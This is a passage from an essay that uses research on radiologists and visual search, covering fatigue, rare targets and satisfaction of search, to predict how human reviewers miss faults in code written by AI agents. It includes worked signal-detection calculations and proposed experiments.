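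Norwegian data fall somewhere in between. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an analysis of mammograms from 610,104 women in which cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases in a session and false alarms fell by 19%. The Norwegian researchers estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the lost detections.

Fatigue seems to impair performance more when readers can't control their pace. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (2014), Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues reanalysed six laboratory studies of radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*, the largest decline came in a session of 100 chest CT scans with a time limit on each, while sessions of 27 to 50 mammograms showed no such decline. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners found little decline over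 time at low or medium workloads, but a clear one when bags came quickly.

### How fast people read code

Viewing times in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order suggest that participants reviewed roughly 315 lines an hour in the first file and 440 in the last, if each file had about 45 lines. Many missed the boundary defect at the slower pace, and more missed it at the faster one.

The researchers assigned the order of the files, not the reading speed, so we can't conclude that the faster pace caused the extra misses. This problem is worse in company case studies of lines reviewed per hour, because reviewers choose their speed and often what they review. They will read a renamed variable quickly and a new payment system slowly. If the slower reviews produce more comments, that may only be because the payment system had more wrong with it.

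The evidence on the size of changes is also mostly correlational. Each file in a larger pull request is less likely to get a comment, which could mean that reviewers run out of time or attention. But large changes also contain more files that need no comment, such as generated ones.

It is also hard to say how overloaded reviewers are. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, and found frequent complaints that agents write code faster than humans can review it. These complaints are evidence of what programmers think, and some of the articles come from vendors with products to sell. On GitHub, agent pull requests received less discussion per changed line than human ones.

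Merge times for agent pull requests have risen since mid-2025, possibly because the queue is growing. Human review also became more common over the same period, so the rise may instead come from reviewers looking at changes they used to merge unread.

### A million lines in 11 days

Above some volume, nobody can read all the code at a sensible speed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme example. Sumner used up to 64 simultaneous copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days under one supervising engineer. Sumner works for Anthropic, so these are a vendor's figures about its own product.

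The table shows how long one person would need to read the code once at 400 lines an hour. This speed is illustrative but within the range in the file-order experiment.

| Code to read | Lines | Hours | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zig code, without comments | 535,496 | About 1,340 | 167 |
| Lines added by the merged change | 1,009,272 | About 2,520 | 315 |

Sumner would have had to read about three lines a second, eight hours a day, to cover every added line within the 11 days. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Keeping up with that would take 195 people, each reading 400 lines an hour.

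Sumner relied mainly on other checks. Bun's existing test suite had over a million individual checks and was written in a language the translation didn't affect. The new version had to pass all of it. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did. In one, the original code called a function inside an `assert`, which checks that something is true. The translation put the call inside Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the version users receive. This removed the call along with the check and broke a feature for web developers. The two lines look almost the same and the code worked in test builds, so a careful human could easily have approved it too.

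The low count of nineteen regressions in a million lines includes only the faults that people have found. A translation is also unusually easy to test, because testers can compare the new program with the old one. They usually have no such reference for a new feature.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary teams. Five people who each review for 10 hours a week can read 20,000 lines at 400 lines an hour. If their agents submit 60,000 lines that week, the team must leave two-thirds unread, read three times as fast, or spend more time reviewing. Once agents submit more code than the team can read at a speed that still finds faults, line-by-line reading can't be the main safeguard. The team has to rely on tests and other automatic checks for most of the code, and save its reading time for the parts where a mistake would do the most harm.

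### Prediction: hurrying costs more than a long day

Radiology research suggests that being rushed should make code reviewers miss more faults than the time of day does. This is an inference, based mainly on evidence that five radiologists missed much more when they were rushed, while hundreds of mammogram readers who set their own pace kept their sensitivity through long sessions.

To test this, researchers could measure how long each programmer normally takes to review a change, then give them a mix of clean changes and changes with planted defects. Each programmer would review some changes at their own pace and others in half their normal time, during both the first and the last hour of an ordinary working day. Researchers would assign changes to these conditions at random so that the harder ones don't cluster in any one condition.

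Halving the review time should lower both sensitivity and discriminability, especially for defects that a reviewer can recognise only by working through an example. Reviewers working at their own pace should mostly raise their criterion for flagging a defect in the last hour, so they should raise fewer false alarms and lose less sensitivity than they would if their time were halved. Hurried reviewers at the end of the day should do worst. If unhurried reviewers lose as much sensitivity by the last hour as fresh reviewers lose when hurried, the prediction is wrong, and the colon scans would have been a better guide to code review than the mammograms.

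## How rarity of defects raises the miss rate

As agents and tests improve, fewer faults reach human reviewers, who may become worse at finding those that remain. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists probably do the same, although the clinical evidence is thinner and researchers disagree about the cause.

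### Looking for tools that are seldom there

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, with no time limit. Wolfe later explained that the pictures imitated the ambiguous, overlapping shapes in medical and luggage X-rays. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

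Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment in 2007. Ten of their participants produced these results:

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The paper gives only the error rates, but d′ and c can be calculated from them. As tools became rarer, d′ stayed the same and c more than doubled. Participants could still tell pictures with tools from those without, but they were less ready to say a tool was there. The values are rough, because participants made only about six false alarms in 9,800 pictures at the lowest prevalence.

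Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses came from pressing the wrong key, so they let another ten participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. This second group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools before corrections, and 4%, 10% and 10% after them. The remaining differences could be due to chance. At 2% prevalence, participants had noticed almost two-thirds of the tools they initially missed, but only after pressing the wrong key. They were answering in under three seconds and had got used to answering "no tool".

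Slips don't explain all the misses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still frequently missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists make many such slips, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Someone who studies a diff for ten minutes should also make few slips, but someone who approves twenty small pull requests in a row may make many.

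### One hundred mammograms, read in two settings

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether rarity affects experts at work. They chose 50 mammograms with visible cancers, some of which an earlier reader had missed, and 50 normal ones with at least two years of clean follow-up.

Over nine months, the researchers inserted these cases into a hospital's ordinary screening work under invented names. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, they added one or two a week, so cancers rose from about 0.3% of the mammograms to only about 1%. Each case went to just one of the 14 radiologists. All 14 had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

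| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The clinic readers missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one found each of the other eight, so all 15 could be seen.

Again, d′ and c are calculated from the published error rates. The rise in c is about three times its standard error if we treat every reading as independent, so it is fairly secure. The fall in d′ is less than one and a half times its standard error and could easily be chance. Evans and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in false positives.

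The study's main weakness is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. The researchers had little choice, because radiologists would have noticed if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would have required thousands of normal cases. They argue that motivation can't explain the results, since radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

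That is a reasonable answer to the worry about effort, but it doesn't address the consequences of a false alarm. A false alarm in the clinic brings a healthy woman back for more tests, whereas one on an old mammogram in a laboratory harms no one. Radiologists might therefore flag more freely in a laboratory at any prevalence, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of rarity.

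Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening. This is probably an upper estimate, because it attributes the whole gap between clinic and laboratory to prevalence. The 30% miss rate applies to fairly subtle cancers that the researchers picked for the study, so it doesn't measure the hospital's overall performance.

### When it makes sense to flag less

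Reviewers can be right to become more reluctant to flag changes when faults are rare. If two changes look equally odd, but one comes from an agent whose changes are faulty half the time and the other from an agent whose changes are faulty one time in a hundred, the second change is much more likely to be fine.

Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors:

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

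p is the prevalence of faults, so (1 − p)/p is the odds that a case is clean before anyone looks at it. The evidence of a fault must outweigh those odds, adjusted for how bad each kind of error is. In the bell-curve model, the log of the strength of evidence is zero at the midpoint between the two curves and rises by d′ for each standard deviation beyond it. Dividing the log of the required evidence by d′ therefore gives a position on the suspicion scale, measured from that midpoint.

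Suppose a reader has a d′ of 1.79, as in the laboratory session, and considers misses and false alarms equally bad. The ideal criterion, c, is 0 at 50% prevalence and ln(99)/1.79, or about 2.57, at 1% prevalence. In 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, a reader using the higher criterion would miss about 95 of the 100 faults and raise about 3 false alarms. Keeping c at 0 would reduce the misses to about 19 but raise over 1,800 false alarms. Missing 95% of the faults is therefore the better result if both errors are equally bad, because it comes with far fewer errors in total.

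Misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal criterion c at 1% prevalence returns to 0. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the ideal c is about −1.3, and the reader should flag most cases.

Assuming a prevalence of 1%, the radiologists' criterion in the clinic would be ideal if a miss were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. Their criterion in the laboratory implies a ratio of less than 2. So they became more reluctant to flag in the clinic, but much less so than would be ideal if the ratio had stayed the same. Perhaps they took the harm of missing a real cancer into account, or people don't adjust their criterion as far as an ideal reader would.

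How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on what the code change does. If it edits a log message, a false alarm might waste ten minutes of the author's time, and a miss might waste as much of someone else's. If it edits code that handles payments, a false alarm still wastes about ten minutes, but a miss could waste weeks. A reviewer who uses the same criterion for both changes is probably flagging too little in the payment code.

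Reviewers may also weigh false alarms and missed faults differently from their employer. A reviewer who raises a false alarm has to deal with an irritated author right away, while a missed fault may affect a colleague or a customer months later. Flagging very little could therefore make sense for the reviewer even when it is bad for everyone else.

Subtle defects are hard to tell from sound code, so the reviewer's d′ is low, and the formula then gives a more extreme ideal criterion. With a d′ of 1, a prevalence of 4.5%, and misses and false alarms equally harmful, the ideal c is about 3, which means approving almost everything. Better evidence, such as the result of running the code on an unusual input, would help this reviewer much more than advice to be stricter or more lenient.

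### Does rarity also make people search less?

If rarity only makes reviewers need stronger evidence before they flag a defect, they could catch the defects they would otherwise miss by flagging on weaker suspicion. That won't be enough if rarity also makes them stop searching sooner.

Much of the evidence for a pure criterion shift comes from the ROC curve, which shows how a reader's hit rate and false alarm rate change together as the criterion moves. The area under the curve is the probability that the reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a 2003 laboratory study of radiologists and found no effect on this area.

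Misses can increase while the area under the ROC curve stays the same, so the study doesn't show that prevalence is irrelevant, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found a shift in the radiologists' confidence ratings that was consistent with a change of criterion.

Most work outside radiology also finds that prevalence shifts the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe these shifts as a consistent finding in the literature. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, prevalence affected the criterion much more than discriminability.

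A d′ calculated from a single hit rate and false alarm rate can be misleading. *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability* (Kundel, 2000) surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection, with prevalence ranging from about 1 to 476 per 1,000. The calculated d′ was 3.9 at low prevalence and 1.4 at high prevalence, which would mean readers were much better when cancer was rare. Kundel suggests that the suspicion curve is wider for abnormal cases than for normal ones, whereas the simple model assumes equal widths. If so, a stricter criterion raises the calculated d′ even when the reader's ability hasn't changed. This effect can't explain the lower d′ in the mammography clinic, because it would have raised d′ there. If anything, the true fall would be larger than the calculated one.

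There is also good evidence that people search for less time when targets are rare. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people answered "absent" faster at low prevalence, though d′ didn't vary with prevalence. They proposed that prevalence affects both how much evidence people need to call an item a target and the quitting threshold that determines when they give up. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that in many misses of rare targets, the searcher never inspected the target.

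Other papers put less weight on searchers quitting early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* states this view in its title, at least for searches of moving displays. *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion* (Collins and Schmidt, 2026) cites earlier work in which people failed to recognise rare targets even when looking straight at them.

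Two experiments by Reed and colleagues show that expectation alone can change how long radiologists search an X-ray. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reports that 22 experienced radiologists in each experiment read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, after the researchers told them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal films. On normal films, readers averaged 8 to 10 seconds when they expected the fewest abnormalities and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most. But Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a news report on one of the experiments, says expectations made no significant difference to the area under the ROC curve.

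Readers nearly doubled their search time without becoming measurably better at telling abnormal films from normal ones. This is less surprising given the earlier finding that four seconds with a chest X-ray was about as good as unlimited time. A radiologist who stops after eight seconds has probably already got most of the useful information from the film.

In code review, by contrast, the reviewer often has to work to find the evidence. A reviewer who stops before working out what a customer at membership level 2 would pay has no reason to suspect the discount condition. Stopping early should therefore reduce discriminability more in code review than in reading chest X-rays, especially for defects that need tracing. This is an inference, but if it is right, a criterion shift might be only part of the problem for code reviewers even if it is most of the problem for radiologists.

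### When radiologists missed the rarest lesion least

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) reports the clearest result against a simple prevalence effect. Ten radiologists and ten novices each viewed 2,000 lung CT images, for at most one second per image. Half the images contained a lesion, and participants had to say which of three types it was or that there was none.

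| Lesion | Share of images | Missed by radiologists | Missed by novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla, an air pocket that is usually harmless | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Ground-glass nodule, sometimes an early cancer | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the common, harmless lesion more often than either of the rarer, serious ones. The novices' miss rates rose with rarity, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

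Nakashima and colleagues think that radiologists take more care over lesions they know to be serious, which would be sensible given the harm a miss can do. They also point out that participants had to identify the lesion, which may have kept them from habitually answering "absent". The task was also easy for the radiologists (d′ above 4), so there were few misses for rarity to increase.

Another possible reason is that half the images contained a lesion, even though cancer was rare. In mammography screening, almost every image is normal. If the effect depends on how often the reader finds anything at all, this experiment shouldn't have produced it.

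Players of an airport-screening game, on the other hand, seemed to respond to the rarity of each item. They searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the gap may come from rare items being unfamiliar or harder to see.

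Code reviewers, much like Nakashima's radiologists, often find something minor, such as a confusing name, but only occasionally find a serious fault. If the miss rate depends on how often reviewers find anything at all, these minor findings should help keep them searching. But if it depends on how rare each kind of fault is, a reviewer could leave five useful comments on naming and still be poor at noticing a missing permission check.

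### Learning that faults are rare

Rarity can affect reviewers' judgement only if they have some sense of how rare defects are. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), medical experts and novices judged whether pictures of blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Blasts made up half of the pictures at first and then a fifth. When participants learned after every picture whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast as blasts became rarer, although the experts changed less. Without feedback, rarity had little or no effect.

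Feedback matters because people learn from it how common the targets are. Someone who answers "normal" nearly every time and is told they are nearly always right will conclude that blasts are rare. The radiologists in the mammography clinic got no feedback on the inserted cases, but they already knew from their work that cancer is rare.

Rarity can have the opposite effect when people have no feedback or prior knowledge. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. As agents improve, reviewers might similarly start to treat small matters of style as defects. They could then request as many changes as before without getting better at catching serious faults.

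A cautious habit can also outlast the conditions that produced it. The novices who did the feedback trials first kept a criterion of about 0.9 in the next set of trials, even though half of the cells were blasts again. By then they no longer got feedback that would have shown them that blasts had become common.

This could be a problem for teams that switch agents, because a reviewer who has approved months of good work from one agent may apply the same criterion to a new agent that makes many more mistakes. Reviewers who distrust agent code from the start may instead stay too strict after the code improves. Most practitioners in Rahman, Alam and colleagues' survey said they initially trust agent code less.

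### How rare serious defects are in agent code

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide the best available figure for defect prevalence. They found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests received a verified fix within 30 days. This is a minimum, and it describes code after any review, so defects must be more common among changes awaiting review if reviewers catch any. However, not every verified fix repairs a serious fault.

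The 4.5% also covers all kinds of fault, so any particular kind must be rarer. Sumner's translation of Bun gives a rough idea of how much rarer. Its 19 known regressions came from about a million added lines, the equivalent of roughly 5,000 changes of 200 lines each.

| Fault | Approximate prevalence | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault with a verified fix within 30 days | 45 per 1,000 merged agent changes | Repository study |
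| Any known regression in the Bun translation | 4 per 1,000 changes of 200 lines | Vendor's count |
| A needed call lost inside `debug_assert!` | At least 0.2 per 1,000 changes of 200 lines | Vendor's count, one known case |

The Bun figures show how rare a particular fault can become by the time a human sees the code. The `debug_assert!` fault would fall well within the rarest category in the airport game. The figures cover only the known faults in a heavily tested translation, so we can infer little from them about ordinary pull requests.

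How often a reviewer encounters defects also depends on the mix of work. A team whose agents mostly update documentation and library versions may see a serious fault once in several hundred changes. Their next change to the login code could be far riskier than that history suggests.

### Fewer escapes despite a higher miss rate

A higher miss rate doesn't mean that more faults reach users. The table applies the 2005 miss rates to 1,000 code changes only as an illustration, because nobody has shown that code reviewers miss faults at these rates.

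| Prevalence | Faulty changes | Miss rate | Caught | Passed | Changes reviewed per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 | 12 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 | 143 |

As the prevalence of defects falls from 50% to 1%, the number that pass review falls from 35 to 3, even though each remaining defect is over four times as likely to pass. Defects fall by a factor of 50, but the number that pass review falls by a factor of only about 12. Other things being equal, a team should still prefer the agent that produces fewer defects, but the prevalence effect is a reason to expect a smaller benefit than the fall in defects suggests.

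If prevalence falls from 10% to 1% but the team merges more than about five times as many changes, more faults will reach users than before. The miss rate could also rise by more than the table shows. The 2005 experiment used the same kinds of target throughout, whereas better agents and tests will probably leave reviewers with the subtler defects.

The last column may matter most for how people work. At 50% prevalence, a reviewer catches a fault in about every second change. At 1%, they review 143 changes for each fault they catch, and they might understandably start to wonder whether the reading is worth their time.

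### Varying prevalence in a code review experiment

No published code review experiment appears to have varied defect prevalence. Fregnan and colleagues planted two defects in every participant's change, so the prevalence was 100%, although participants didn't know this. Each participant reviewed only one change and presumably expected defects about as often as in their ordinary work. We can't infer from their miss rates how they would have performed after a hundred clean changes.

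The main difficulty in testing this effect on code reviewers is the amount of reading. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer has to read 1,000 changes to see ten faulty ones. A prevalence of 5% is more practical and close to the verified-fix rate. Eighty programmers could each review 200 short changes over two weeks, which would take about ten hours at three minutes per change. Half the programmers would get 10 changes with a serious planted defect, and the other half would get 100. Both groups would see the same 10 faulty changes and the same 100 clean ones, mixed in with the rest, and only these would count towards the results.

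All participants would work in the same setting with the same instructions about the consequences of a false alarm, which avoids the main weakness of the mammography study. After each change, researchers would tell participants whether it contained a planted defect, so that both groups learned how common defects were. A later version could withhold this feedback. Participants would also rate their suspicion of each change from 0 to 100, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether someone who approved a change had noticed something suspicious and approved it anyway. The software would record which files participants opened and how long they spent on the clean changes.

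Radiology research predicts that the 5% group will miss more of the ten shared defects, raise fewer false alarms and spend less time on clean changes. The area under the ROC curve should be about the same in both groups for defects visible in a single line. It should be smaller in the 5% group for defects that a reviewer can find only by tracing a value or opening another file, because reviewers in that group will more often stop before finding any evidence.

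If the area under the ROC curve is the same for both kinds of defect, rarity only changes how readily reviewers flag, and asking them to report weaker suspicions should recover most of the lost detections. If both groups miss the same share of the shared defects, the prevalence effect doesn't carry over to code review, at least at 5% prevalence. The experiment would also give teams a baseline for judging remedies, such as adding known defects to the review queue or having an automated reader prompt the human. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly persistent in visual search, so it would be useful to know whether it affects code reviewers before trying to fix it.

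## How finding one fault hides another

When a code change contains two faults, a reviewer who finds one may become less likely to find the other. Radiologists noticed this in their own work in the 1960s. They called it "satisfaction of search" because they assumed that a reader who found something felt satisfied and stopped looking. Many psychologists now prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. In a review of the research, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that the effect accounts for up to a third of some kinds of reading error.

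### The same fault, alone and beside another

Since 1990, Berbaum and other researchers have mostly used matched images to test whether finding one abnormality hides another. They take a chest X-ray with a real, subtle abnormality and make a copy with an artificial lung nodule added. Radiologists read both versions. If they find the subtle abnormality less often in the copy, the nodule must be responsible, because nothing else differs. Comparing X-rays that have one abnormality with different X-rays that have two wouldn't show much, because the second group might be harder to read for other reasons.

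The nodule can make readers miss other abnormalities in two ways. In early studies, which used film, readers found fewer of the other abnormalities but raised as many false alarms as they did without the nodule, so their discriminability fell. In later studies, which used digital X-rays, false alarms fell too, which suggests that readers had raised their criterion for reporting an abnormality. Adamo and colleagues say it is unclear why the pattern changed.

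### Why the second fault goes missing

The original explanation was that radiologists miss a second abnormality because they stop searching soon after finding the first. When Berbaum's group tested this in 1991, radiologists missed more of the other abnormalities in X-rays with an added nodule, but spent just as long on those X-rays as on the ones without it. Wolfe concluded that the explanation was wrong. However, the total time included examining and reporting the nodule, so the radiologists may have spent less time looking for anything else.

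*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of chest CT scans. When a scan contained an added nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on the rest.

The best evidence against early stopping comes from eye tracking. In one study of chest X-rays, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so most of the misses were failures to recognise or correctly judge an abnormality, not failures to look at it. Stopping early could explain these misses only if looking longer would have changed the reader's judgement.

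Another possibility is that readers start looking for more of what they have just found. In a simulated baggage search with close to 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. But the effect persisted even for identical targets, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

Similarity may also matter less to experts. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023), 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students searched computer-generated mammograms for masses and specks of calcium. After finding one lesion, students found a second of the same kind 36.7% of the time, but a second of the other kind only 18.9%. For experienced readers, the figures were 29.4% and 29.8%. Experienced readers still found second lesions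 of the same kind about two seconds sooner than lesions of the other kind, so the first lesion seems to have guided their search a little.

Finding one target may also use up attention or memory that the reader needs to find the next. People are more likely to miss a second target if they look at it within about half a second of looking at the first. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets when the first one vanished as soon as they found it, perhaps because they no longer had to keep it in mind.

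The 2021 review lists no experiments that contradict this explanation, partly because the explanation is vague about why finding one target uses up these resources and why similar targets should be easier to find. A half-second lapse seems unlikely to matter much to someone who spends ten minutes on a diff. Keeping a complicated bug in mind while writing a comment about it could matter more, but that is a guess, since these experiments didn't measure it.

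### Faces hidden in a forest

The strongest evidence for early stopping comes from a 2026 experiment by Hollingworth and colleagues. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, which are cluttered somewhat like dense breast tissue. Some faces were obvious and others blended into the background. Each scene with two faces had two matching versions, one with only the obvious face and one with only the subtle face. Participants saw only one version of each scene and had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

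| | 60 lay participants | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the subtle face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the subtle face beside an obvious one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Found the obvious face when it was alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |

When the obvious face was present, detection fell by about 10 percentage points among lay participants and about 18 among radiologists. The radiologists' figure is much less certain, because there were few of them and each saw only six scenes of each type. They were searching forest scenes, so the result shows that their training didn't protect them in an unfamiliar search, but not how much they would miss in an X-ray.

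Both lay participants and radiologists gave up sooner after finding something. In scenes where lay participants missed the subtle face, they searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing and 12.8 seconds if they had found the obvious face, not counting the time they took to report it.

After finding an obvious face that was alone in its scene, some lay participants searched for another 2.4 seconds on average, and others for 21.2 seconds. Those who searched for longer found more of the subtle faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), and the presence of an obvious face reduced their detection of subtle faces by less (r = −0.32). The second correlation is more relevant, because patient people should find more subtle faces in any scene. It is fairly weak, accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people.

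Stopping sooner after finding an obvious face may also have been partly sensible, because a subtle one was then less likely to be there. A third of the scenes with an obvious face also had a subtle one (12 of 36), compared with half of the scenes without an obvious face (12 of 24). The researchers didn't tell participants these proportions, but subtle faces were also less common alongside obvious ones in the practice scenes, so participants may have had some sense of the pattern.

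### Why simple comparisons exaggerate the effect

Many researchers have counted only the cases in which people found the obvious target first, because they usually want to know what happens after that. This makes the effect look larger than it is, because it excludes the cases in which the subtle target was easy enough to find first and keeps all the cases in which people missed it.

Suppose lay participants look at 100 scenes with two faces, and finding one face has no effect on finding the other. They should find the subtle face in about 58 scenes, as they do when it is alone. In the real experiment, when participants found both faces, they found the obvious one first 88% of the time. So they find the subtle face second in about 51 of the 58 scenes and first in the other 7. A researcher who drops those 7 scenes is left with 51 finds and 42 misses, a detection rate of 55%. This is three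 points lower, even though finding the obvious face had no effect on finding the subtle one.

Becker and colleagues proposed a correction for this in 2020. In the version that Hollingworth and colleagues use, it is:

expected rate = (P × F) / (P × F + 1 − P)

P is the share of subtle targets that people find when there is no obvious one, and F is the share of double finds in which they find the obvious target first. For the lay participants, the expected rate is (0.583 × 0.88) / (0.583 × 0.88 + 0.417), or about 55%. Their actual rate after finding the obvious face was 46.2%. About 3 points of the 12-point gap between 58.3% and 46.2% therefore come from the way of counting, and about 9 seem to be a real effect. For radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the actual rate was 47.4%.

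The bias can be much larger than this. Adamo and colleagues' review describes four ways of analysing the same data. Counting only cases where people found the obvious target first gave an effect of 1.63 standard deviations, while Becker's method gave 0.95.

The virtual mammograms may be a more extreme case. Readers found 52.2% of lesions that were alone but only 29.6% of second lesions (whichever one the reader hadn't found first), a gap of nearly 23 points. If the two lesions in an image were equally hard to find, readers would find each one first about half the time, so F would be 0.5 and the expected rate for second lesions only 35%. The real loss would then be about 6 points. This calculation is rough because some lesions were surely easier than others, but it suggests that much of the gap may come from how second lesions were counted.

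### Checklists, spoken search and other remedies

Describing aloud what they are looking at may make readers less likely to miss a second abnormality. *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000) was designed to find out whether readers failed to recognise the second abnormality or recognised it and dismissed it. Twenty readers described what they were looking at as they searched 58 chest X-rays. Most of the misses that the nodule caused were failures of recognition, but there were fewer of them than usual, and the nodule no longer reduced the area under the ROC curve. The researchers suggested that talking had made readers search more deliberately.

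In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) tested whether a written checklist would do the same for another 20 readers. They found no satisfaction of search, but the average area under the ROC curve was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had described their search aloud in the earlier study. The checklist may have removed the gap between the two versions of each X-ray by making people worse at reading both. The researchers concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending it.

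Later accounts of this work are confusing. AuntMinnie's *A checklist* quotes the researchers as saying that the checklist "fails to prevent" the effect, which seems inconsistent with their finding no effect. It also reports that 18 of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. The 2021 review says that checklists "did affect" these errors, but the same sentence contrasts this with searches where checklists help, so the word "not" is probably missing.

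Readers in the 2006 study had to look away from the X-ray to use the checklist, so Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists use a spoken one in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016). Adding a nodule to the X-rays still made the radiologists much more reluctant to report other abnormalities.

Radiologists still recommend checklists. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests using one, looking over the whole image before focusing on the main finding, and searching again afterwards. The second search would at least counter early stopping, but the forest experiment didn't test it.

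Technical aids have done little better. In one study, computer marks on suspicious areas made no difference to satisfaction of search, although the 2021 review cites a possible exception. Injecting a dye to highlight some areas made the problem worse, perhaps because it drew attention away from everything else.

The most successful remedy in the laboratory has been to remove the first target once it is found. Researchers have either made it vanish immediately or ended the search and shown the same display a little later without it. With the second method, people found the remaining target as often as if it had always been alone. A radiologist can't remove a tumour from an X-ray, although software could cover it up. In code review, the author removes the first fault by fixing it.

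### When a reviewer can already see a comment about a bug

In the closest code review experiment, *Primers or Reminders*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review one of two short Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half the developers could see a comment from another reviewer pointing out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers counted how many people found the other two bugs.

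The comment on the first change was about a missing check for null, an empty value that can crash a program. The comment on the second was about a special case in which the code returned the wrong result.

| Comment pointed out | Bug left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing null check | Another missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing null check | Wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
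| Wrong result | Another wrong result | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Wrong result | Missing null check | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about the missing null check made reviewers about five times as likely to find the other missing one. (The paper's figure of 12 is an odds ratio.) Reviewers don't usually look for this fault in a function's inputs because they expect the calling code to have checked them, so the comment seems to have reminded them to look.

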